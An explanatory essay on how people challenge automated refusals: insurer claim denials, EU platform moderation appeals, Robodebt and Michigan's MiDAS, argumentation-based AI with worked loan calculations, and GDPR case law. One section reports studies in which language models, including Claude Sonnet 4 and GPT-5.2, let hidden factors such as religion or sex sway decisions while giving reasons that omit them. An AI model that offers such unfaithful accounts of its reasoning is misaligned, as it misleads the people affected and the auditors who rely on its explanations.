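These figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by people. Insurers must have a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of decisions, and clinical staff review requests, but how much they rely on software is disputed. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two dead patients accuse UnitedHealth of letting the tool override doctors, which the company denies. The news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff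 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, but UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide".

The much-repeated 90% error rate that the lawsuit attributes to nH Predict is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of decisions that were wrong, as ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* explains. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) has since found a similar rate for naviHealth's decisions on nursing facilities. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. NaviHealth refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. These numbers are a good reason to inspect naviHealth's work, but they are not enough to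 determine how many of its refusals were wrong or what part the software played.

### Complaints to social media platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform free of charge and also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

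*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog's analysis of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms upheld 39% of them at least in part. YouTube reversed its decision in about 10% of cases and TikTok in 46%. In the same six months, users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints.

The outside bodies mostly decide for the user, though often without seeing the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, made over 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026 and found for the user in 88% of them. But in most of those cases the platform had not sent the material, so the centre decided against it by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these totals:

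| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user, by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This figure better indicates how often platforms were wrong in these disputes, though it too covers only people who complained.

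A user who wins a challenge may still get nothing if the platform does not carry out the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues compare the dispute bodies' reports in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. At one body, User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% against Meta. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms' cooperation, but that interest cannot explain such large differences between platforms. The formula for appeals therefore needs a third factor, the share of successful challenges that the organisation acts on.

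It is even harder to say how many of these decisions software made. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the 630 million notices that eight platforms filed in an EU database in the second half of 2025, each recording one moderation decision. The paper cites earlier studies that found X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation elsewhere, but described the same kind of decision as not fully automated in the database. Until the platforms clarify which description is correct, nobody can compare how often human and automated decisions are reversed.

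### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

The insurers and the platforms make many different mistakes in individual cases. Mistakes are harder to correct through appeals when an organisation makes the same one about everybody.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the government's tax records gave only annual income. When those records disagreed with the income a person had reported, and the person did not explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. Averaging her 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights made it look as if she had earned 500 dollars in each, including those when she had reported nothing. The government then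 sent her a debt notice, and she had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

Individual appeals exposed the flaw early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other people with similar debts could not learn of the ruling.

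In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took two clients' cases to the Federal Court. The government cut the first woman's debt to zero, which ended her case before the court could rule on the method. The second client, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the government had dropped nearly all of her debt. That November the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone, and then conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful. In 2020, with a class action heading to trial, the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars. The Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

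Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. If an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first heard of the accusation when their refund failed to arrive, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

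Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A separate class action settled for $20 million.

In both places, the method stayed in use after people won their own appeals. Each loss cost the organisation just one debt. Change came when a court ruling, or the threat of one, put the method itself and all the money it had brought in at risk. Individual cases supplied the plaintiffs and the documents. In Australia, they also produced a tribunal's legal reasoning two years before the government gave way. An outside audit with access to the records might have found either fault sooner, but the Australian government already had Carney's ruling and did not act on it.

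### Who gets as far as an appeal

The people an organisation treats worst are sometimes unable to complain. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Nursing home residents are often too ill to appeal on their own. Appeal rates also vary by insurer. Patients and doctors appealed about 20% of refusals by CVS Health but under 2% of those by Kaiser.

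Social media users have often failed to find a way to appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a pre-DSA survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 users who had dealt with moderation. Some platforms offered no appeal. Many of the 230 people who did appeal had received no instructions or never got a reply. The DSA obliges platforms to tell users about the outside bodies that review disputes, but Appeals Centre Europe, one of those bodies, complains that platforms still do so badly. Its own forms are available in only seven of the EU's 24 official languages.

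The people with the most to lose can get the least help from challenging a decision. A suspended account may hold years of photographs or provide someone's income, and suspensions were the most common dispute that Appeals Centre Europe received. It had the power to consider more than 5,000 of these disputes but decided fewer than 150 after seeing the content. Platforms may also suspend people who make too many groundless complaints. They did so 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and over 90% of those suspensions were at YouTube. This may deter time-wasters, but the platform that rejected the complaints also judges whether they were groundless.

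An appeal may not address what people object to. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several designs for appealing a Facebook suspension. None made participants see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal did. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but they also attacked the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, which someone reviewing a single account cannot change. In later workshops, Vaccaro and other colleagues asked people from communities with a history of moderation problems to design something better. These participants wanted, among other things, people like themselves to take part in the decisions.

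Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people trying to secure land rights in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Officials made many of these decisions without algorithms, but people would face much the same obstacles if algorithms were used. They needed someone to find out what had happened to an application, gather papers and go back to the office repeatedly. Charity workers and lawyers did this over long periods. The researchers conclude that the institutions making the decisions should carry more of the burden, starting by preventing wrong refusals.

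People who have a lawyer can still struggle to challenge automated decisions. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. They asked about software that the prosecution uses as evidence or to find suspects, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Defenders struggled to learn how developers had tested the software, and to find and pay experts who would help. They also faced judges and jurors who accepted the software's results uncritically. Defenders were short of time too. Jin and Salehi cite a report that some in New Orleans each had to handle more than 19,000 minor cases in a year, which left seven minutes for each client.

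Several defenders described winning the right to examine a program closely, only for the prosecution to withdraw the evidence. This may be very good for the client, but it means that no court examines whether the program works, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start again. The Australian government similarly dropped its claim against the first woman by cancelling her debt. Lawyers have to serve their own client, so they can hardly refuse such an offer for the sake of other people.

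### What a human reviewer adds

An appeal usually ends with a person looking at the file, but that person may check very little. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. They used a system that flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputed the account. In Michigan, the unemployment agency reviewed about 31,000 fraud findings in which employees had played some part, and 44% were wrong. That is far better than the 93% error rate for fully automated findings, though the employees may have had easier cases.

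Reviewers who do intervene often make decisions worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often than their peers hired workers who left sooner. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some people can evidently improve on an algorithm's decisions.

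The best evidence that human reviewers can catch wrong scores comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice that a score did not fit the case.

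An insurer's reviewer can have the same advantage. A doctor who appeals can point to a test result that the insurer overlooked, and the reviewer can look it up. But people can also overlook evidence when making the initial decision. The Inspector General traced many wrong payment denials to staff who had missed a document in the file.

One proposal is to let software make the first decision and to use people only on appeal. This saves labour, and it leaves most correct decisions alone. Whether it reduces errors depends on who appeals. Take the reviewer from Huq's argument, who reverses 60% of wrong refusals and 20% of right ones, and give that person different sets of the lender's 105 refusals:

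| Who appeals | Wrong refusals reviewed | Right refusals reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25 | 80 | 15 | 16 |
| Mostly people with a good case | 15 | 8 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Mostly people with a bad case | 5 | 40 | 3 | 8 |

The same mediocre reviewer does harm in the first and last rows but much good in the middle one. Huq's wealthy parents, who protest against correct grades, belong in the last row, and an applicant who has seen her file and found another woman's default in it belongs in the middle one. So giving people the evidence before they decide whether to appeal may improve the results more than training the reviewers would. But even in the middle row, 16 of the 25 wrong refusals stand, 10 of them because nobody appealed.

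### Reaching the people who do not appeal

Offering representation, the obvious remedy for people who cannot manage an appeal alone, may not improve their chances of winning. *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports an experiment with people who had asked a Harvard student legal service for help with unemployment benefit appeals. Those randomly offered representation were not detectably more likely to win than the others, and their cases took longer. But many of the others found a representative elsewhere. Everyone in the study had also already sought help, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would never have appealed, for whom a representative might matter most.

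Groups can also complain about many cases at once. Three European organisations that campaign against hate speech or for better media coverage sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes in which it could review the posts. It disagreed with the platforms in 68% of them. For digiQ, a Slovak association, the figure was 84%, mostly for posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or never checked. A Roma user who saw one such post could not have shown that the platform had a general problem with Slovak. The centre knows of only a handful of these decisions that platforms have carried out. It also rules only on individual posts, which leaves the platform to fix the general problem.

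Class actions have a stronger record, at least in Australia and Michigan, because a court can order or approve payment to people who never complained. But they are slow. Australians waited more than three years after the first tribunal ruling to be promised a refund.

An organisation could reach such people sooner if it had to look for similar cases whenever someone won an appeal. Suppose that one fault in the lender's software causes *k* wrong refusals, and that each person has the same 8% chance as before of appealing and winning, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

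1 − 0.92^k

The chance that at least one affected person appeals successfully is 8% for a fault that affects one person, 81% for a fault that affects 20 people and 98% for one that affects 50. If a single successful appeal led the lender to correct every case with the same cause, appeals would catch most widespread faults even though few people appealed. One-off mistakes, such as a clerk's typing error, would still stand 92% of the time. The calculation also assumes that people can see what to complain about, but many people in Michigan could not because they never saw the questionnaire.

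Two cases in the Inspector General's files show how this might work. One insurer refused to pay for a 74-year-old man's radiotherapy because its system did not recognise the dates it had already approved. The hospital or clinic disputed the refusal with a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and corrected the system. Another insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and refused the claim. The insurer noticed the error only when the Inspector General asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

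A random sample, which does not depend on complaints, revealed the second fault. The Inspector General estimated from 250 files that the 15 insurers would wrongly refuse about 85,000 requests for care in a year. The federal agency that runs Medicare agreed to make insurers look for the causes of such errors. That should help later patients, but the Inspector General did not recommend that insurers reopen their past refusals.

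## Whether software can conduct the exchange of arguments

If more wrongly refused people appealed, someone would have to answer them. A French university department that spent half an hour on each of 1,000 requests would need 500 hours of staff time, whereas a standard letter takes seconds. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues want the system itself to present the justification and respond to objections. That could make it practical to give everyone a reasoned reply, provided that the software can assess objections its builders did not foresee.

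### Attacks, defences and stalemates

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a diagram. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out from the arrows alone which arguments can be accepted together. He called a set of arguments "admissible" if its members do not attack each other and they counterattack every outside argument that attacks any of them.

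Suppose the lender argues for refusal because the applicant has two recent defaults. The applicant attacks this argument by saying that one of the defaults belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender's argument is no longer admissible by itself, because it does not counter hers. The lender replies that both records carry her date of birth. This attacks her argument, so the lender's two arguments are admissible together. If she then shows that a clerk copied the date from her file, the lender's arguments are no longer admissible unless it has another reply.

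Other disputes end in stalemate. "The limit is fair because it protects borrowers" and "the limit is unfair because it shuts out part-time workers" attack each other, so each is admissible alone but not with the other. Under a cautious version of the theory, neither argument is accepted, though a bolder version allows either. Software can recognise the stalemate, but a person still has to choose between the arguments.

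### What a challenge needs

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that this way of reasoning suits challenges to automated decisions. They think such challenges need explanations, grounds, interaction and redress. In their example, a lender counts people as continuously employed if they have a job and have taken no career breaks. It lends to all of them and refuses everyone else.

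An applicant who has taken parental leave and is refused without an explanation could still object, but she would have little to say. If she learns that career breaks counted against her, she can defend her own. If she sees the rule itself, she can object that it penalises everyone who takes parental leave. Leofante and colleagues therefore think a list of influential factors, such as the one SHAP provides, is not enough for some challenges. They also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the system actually reached its decision.

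Her grounds are the reasons and evidence she offers, such as a letter showing that her employer encouraged a break for training. Without them, the lender has nothing to assess. Interaction matters because most explanation methods produce one output and don't allow follow-up questions. Redress means the lender can change what she has successfully challenged, for example by adding exceptions to its rule for parental leave and training.

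Leofante and colleagues also allow the challenger to be software, so an applicant might send a program to argue for her. They cite existing work on each of the four parts but say that combining the parts into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

### One refusal in numbers

Lenders rarely just accept or reject an argument. Later versions of the theory therefore add arrows for support and give each argument a starting strength, or base score, between 0 and 1. A rule then calculates the argument's final strength from its base score and the arguments for and against it. Many recent systems use a rule called DF-QuAD, which *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) sets out in two steps.

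The first step combines the attackers of an argument, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, into a single number:

a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

The supporters combine in the same way into s, and either number is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. The second step adjusts the base score b:

- b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if the support is at least as strong as the attack;
- b − b × (a − s), if the attack is stronger.

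Suppose "refuse the loan" starts at 0.5 and the lender refuses if it ends above 0.5. "Two recent defaults" supports refusal with a strength of 0.6, and "stable job" attacks it with a strength of 0.3. The support is stronger by 0.3, so refusal ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

The applicant now attacks the defaults with "one belongs to a namesake". The effect depends on the weight of her argument:

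| Weight of her argument | Strength of "two recent defaults" | Strength of "refuse the loan" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument made | 0.60 | 0.65 | Refused |
| 0.8 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.12) = 0.41 | Approved |
| 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.56 | Refused |

The applicant gets the loan if her argument has a weight of at least 0.5. She and the lender could agree on every argument in the diagram and still disagree about the loan, so the dispute is now about who sets the weights.

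A weight is a poor tool for this objection, because the second default is either hers or not, and a clerk can check which. If it is not, the lender should delete it and decide how serious one default is. Weights make more sense for matters of judgment, such as how far a stable job makes up for a default.

Under this rule, repeating an argument also strengthens it. Suppose the lender gives her argument a weight of 0.3, and she submits it again in different words. If the software counts this as a second argument, the two combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The defaults drop to 0.294, refusal drops to 0.497, and she gets the loan without adding anything new. A working system would have to recognise when two arguments are the same.

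### Who sets the weights

One option is to let users conduct the exchange themselves. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and gives each a base score. Users can change a score with a slider, add their own arguments or upload documents, and the site recalculates the result. This suits people making up their own minds. A lender could not let applicants change the scores, because they could then approve their own loans.

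In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start from the result a person wants and look for weights that produce it. Here each arrow also has a weight, which represents how much one argument matters to another. Their algorithm measures how sensitive the result is to each arrow, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats until it reaches the target. They tested it on randomly generated diagrams of 10 to 100 arguments, with targets they knew to be attainable. It succeeded every time, in less than 1.5 seconds on average.

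Their leading example is a film recommender, where a user who dislikes a film's high rating can adjust the weights to her own taste. A loan is different because the lender also has a stake in the result. Yin and colleagues prove that adjusting the arrows' weights can produce any result between a minimum and a maximum. The refusal above scores at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, if the stable job is ignored, and at least 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, if the defaults are ignored. The same arguments can therefore yield an approval or a refusal. The algorithm could show the applicant which weight she needs to dispute, but it could equally help a lender find weights to defend a decision it has already made.

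A language model could set the weights for both sides, but the evidence on how well models do this is discouraging. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes another argument-based system, reports that models tend to give extreme scores, often between 0.8 and 1 whatever the argument's quality. In the loan example, an irrelevant objection to the defaults would win the loan if the model scored it at 0.8. To limit extreme scores, the system rules out exactly 0 and 1 and averages separate marks for relevance, evidence and logic. *ArgBench* (2026) analysed errors by three open models and found them good at spotting personal attacks but poor at detecting fallacies and at scoring how reasonable an argument is. Stronger models may do better, but an applicant would still want to know why her argument received a low score.

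### Correcting the rule as well as the case

The insurers, platforms and welfare agencies whose decisions people appealed often corrected one case without fixing what caused the error. Dejl, Williams and Toni built ArgEval to avoid this. The system prepares its arguments and weights before it receives any case, so a correction carries over to later cases.

In an application to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, a language model reads four sets of clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments and writes arguments for and against each. Every argument has a base score and a condition for when it applies, such as the tumour involving certain parts of the brain. When a case arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from the patient's description. The software then removes the arguments that do not apply and uses DF-QuAD to score each treatment.

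The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The 3,240 correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed. The best version matched 88% of them, about the same as language models that scored the treatments directly. Other versions matched as few as 44%, depending on design choices such as whether the model also set each treatment's starting score. The measure was lenient, since a score of 0.4 counted as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

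To test the effect of a challenge, Dejl and colleagues looked at how one version of the system ranked treatments for an elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It had ranked surgery and a strong course of radiotherapy too high. They changed a few weights in the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract for surgery. Across all patients, matches rose from 80% to 88%, an increase of about 250 recommendations.

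This result is promising for anyone who wants one appeal to help other people. But the researchers already knew the correct answers and could see every part of the system, while a refused loan applicant would know only that she disagreed with the decision. A bad correction would also spread as easily as a good one. If a persuasive applicant got the weight of a default wrongly lowered, it would be lowered for everybody. A lender could reduce that risk by testing each proposed change on past applications before adopting it.

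### Proposals that keep a person in charge

Two 2026 papers propose using arguments to help people decide. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language model should write the arguments and a separate program should work out which ones to accept. Each argument would link to the passage it came from, so readers could catch invented facts. If a doctor added that a patient could not safely take a drug, the program would recalculate and might withdraw its recommendation.

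They also warn that checking and correcting the arguments may take longer than doing the work without the software. Somebody must also decide who opens the dialogue, how to resolve disagreements and when to stop. The decision about when to stop is especially important for a loan applicant, because she has little right to a reply if the lender can end the exchange whenever it likes.

The other proposal builds on evaluative AI, an idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller. The software presents several options with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one decision. A loan officer might see arguments for and against approving a loan, refusing it and offering a smaller one. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking the options by the strength of their arguments and letting people challenge the evidence,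 the weights or the ranking.

They set out principles that such a ranking should satisfy. One is that adding evidence for an option must never lower its rank, which would assure the applicant that a good argument could not hurt her. Several existing scoring rules satisfy this. They also propose that small changes in the weights should not cause large reversals in the ranking, but do not know whether existing rules satisfy this principle. In the loan example, changing the weight of her objection from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a refusal into an approval.

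None of the papers on these systems and proposals reports a test with people who had been refused something. ArgEval's patients were invented, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to later work. The weight-finding experiment used random diagrams, the paper on the website describes a demonstration without a user study, and the two proposals report no experiments. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) did test people, using loan applications, and compared a dashboard with several kinds of chat interface, one of them evaluative. But its participants decided on the applications, as a loan officer would.

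### Reasons a model leaves out

A lender could skip the diagrams and ask a language model to decide on the loan and write a letter explaining the decision. The main objection is that the reasons in the letter may not be what caused a refusal. A model can write fluent arguments for either side, and the applicant sees only the ones in her letter.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but are missing from their stated reasoning. They gave seven models, most of them released in 2025, up to 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as job and university applications. A language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of them. The researchers flagged a factor if it changed decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain and the model being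 tested cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and did not mention religion in either reply. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejection and said good credit outweighed it in the approval. Each letter would have looked reasonable to the person who received it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12% of the pairs where the decision changed.

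The effects on loans were small, from 1.5 to 6 points. All the flagged effects of sex favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. A single changed decision proves little, because each model answered each version only once and might have answered differently on another try. The language model that wrote the pairs may also have made unintended changes, although the researchers filtered out many such cases. Arcuschin and colleagues leave others to decide which influences are unfair, but an applicant who read only her own letter could not have found any of these influences.

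More favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit, and explained their answers. Five models, some of them among the eighteen, then predicted each model's answers to slightly different cases, with and without the explanations. The researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

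(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

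The two studies are compatible, because a letter that mentions defaults and income can help people predict most of a model's decisions even if it omits religion, which changes only a few. The average helps an auditor judge how far to trust the letters, but an applicant cannot tell from it whether hers is misleading. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

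Researchers also disagree about how much insight models have into their own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that models' explanations come from introspection, and finds existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for these explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The advantage was only two to four percentage points on their measure, but it held even when the other models were stronger. A lender would lose even this advantage if it used a separate scoring model to decide, because the language model writing the letter would be explaining another system's decision.

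*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking a model for reasons may also affect its decision. A lender that tested its model without asking for explanations therefore can't assume that the results still hold once it starts asking for them.

### Separating the arguments from the verdict

Argument-based systems deal with part of this problem by not letting the language model give the verdict. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write arguments for and against a factual claim and another to score them. The DF-QuAD algorithm then calculates the claim's strength, and fixed cut-offs turn it into "true", "false" or "uncertain". On two sets of claims, the system did better than earlier argument-based systems and was competitive with models that answered directly.

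The explanation accurately shows how the verdict was reached, because the verdict is calculated only from the listed arguments and scores. Anyone can repeat the calculation, remove an argument and see what changes. A lender could also send every "uncertain" case to a person, so that staff time goes mainly to the closest decisions.

The system is not yet ready to handle a loan dispute. Its arguments all address the claim directly, so the diagram cannot include an objection to another argument, such as "one of the defaults belongs to someone with the same name". It does not yet consult outside evidence, so it could not look up whose default it was. The argument writer is also rewarded in training for correct verdicts, without any check that each argument is sound, so a correct verdict may rest on bad arguments.

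The scores can also contain a hidden influence. Suppose two applicants have the same record but different religions. A model weighs their two recent defaults at 0.35 for the first applicant and 0.25 for the second, and weighs a stable job at 0.3 for both. The final score for refusal is 0.525 for the first and 0.475 for the second, so only the first is refused. Each explanation correctly describes how the software calculated the result, but neither mentions religion.

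The influence is at least easier to find than in a letter, because an auditor can compare the scores for the same argument across many files. ArgEval goes further by fixing the scores before it receives a case, so two people with the same recorded facts get the same weights. The influence can still enter when the model extracts the facts from the description, but a person can compare its output with the file. The choice of arguments is harder to check. If the model omits ten years of rent paid on time, the calculation accurately reflects an incomplete list, and the applicant has to notice the gap and add the argument herself.

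All this assumes that the diagram makes the decision. If a lender keeps its old scoring model and draws a diagram afterwards to answer complaints, the arguments are again an account of a decision that the model made without them. Some scoring models can be converted exactly, and Yin and colleagues describe how to turn certain neural networks into argument diagrams, with each artificial neuron as an argument and each connection as an attack or a support. Such a diagram would be faithful to the model, but the applicant would have to dispute the weight of a neuron, which nobody gave as a reason for refusing her.

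## What legal rights to reasons and review have delivered

Refused applicants already have some legal rights that do not depend on software being able to argue. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people rights against automated refusals since 2018, and US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Both laws have been in force long enough to compare the rights they grant with what people have obtained.

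### What the GDPR promises

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her about as seriously. The regulation gives the example of an automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent.

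Even when the organisation relies on a contract or on the applicant's consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer her at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 also lets her obtain a copy of her data, from which she could discover that one of the two defaults recorded against her belongs to another woman.

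The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many people. Suppose two women with identical files apply for loans. Software refuses the first. A loan officer reads the second woman's score, phones her employer and then refuses her. Both women can see their data, but only the first has a right to a hearing under Article 22(3), because a person has already decided the second woman's case, though not necessarily any better than the software would have.

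Article 22(3) also does not specify how strong the applicant's evidence must be before the lender has to reverse a refusal, or whether the lender must justify the limit it applied as well as its calculations.

### A score that counts as a decision

When one company calculates a score and another uses it, each can say that the other made the automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers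 made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to her because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A regulator can therefore act on a breach without waiting for a complaint.

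Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The judgment sets no percentage for when a bank draws strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants clearly does, but one that refuses 60 might not. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's own refusal, whether one of the exceptions allowed SCHUFA's scoring, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions attached to it. OQ had complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018. Five years later she had won an important point about who owed her an answer, but the answer still depended on the German court.

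### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case concerns what such an answer must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, CK, after an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcement said it was satisfied. CK went to court again. The second court noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, even though the real assessment had lost her the contract.

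That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum CK should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

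An invented example shows why someone would want other people's scores. Suppose the company gives CK 80 points for age, 90 for address and 70 for sex, and reports a total score of 80. A second customer gets 40, 90 and 70 for the same three factors.

| Possible formula | CK's score | Second customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 80 | 67 |
| Average of address and sex | 80 | 80 |
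| Age alone | 80 | 40 |

All three formulas produce CK's score, so she could not tell from her own file whether the company had really weighted the factors equally, but the second customer's score would show whether it had.

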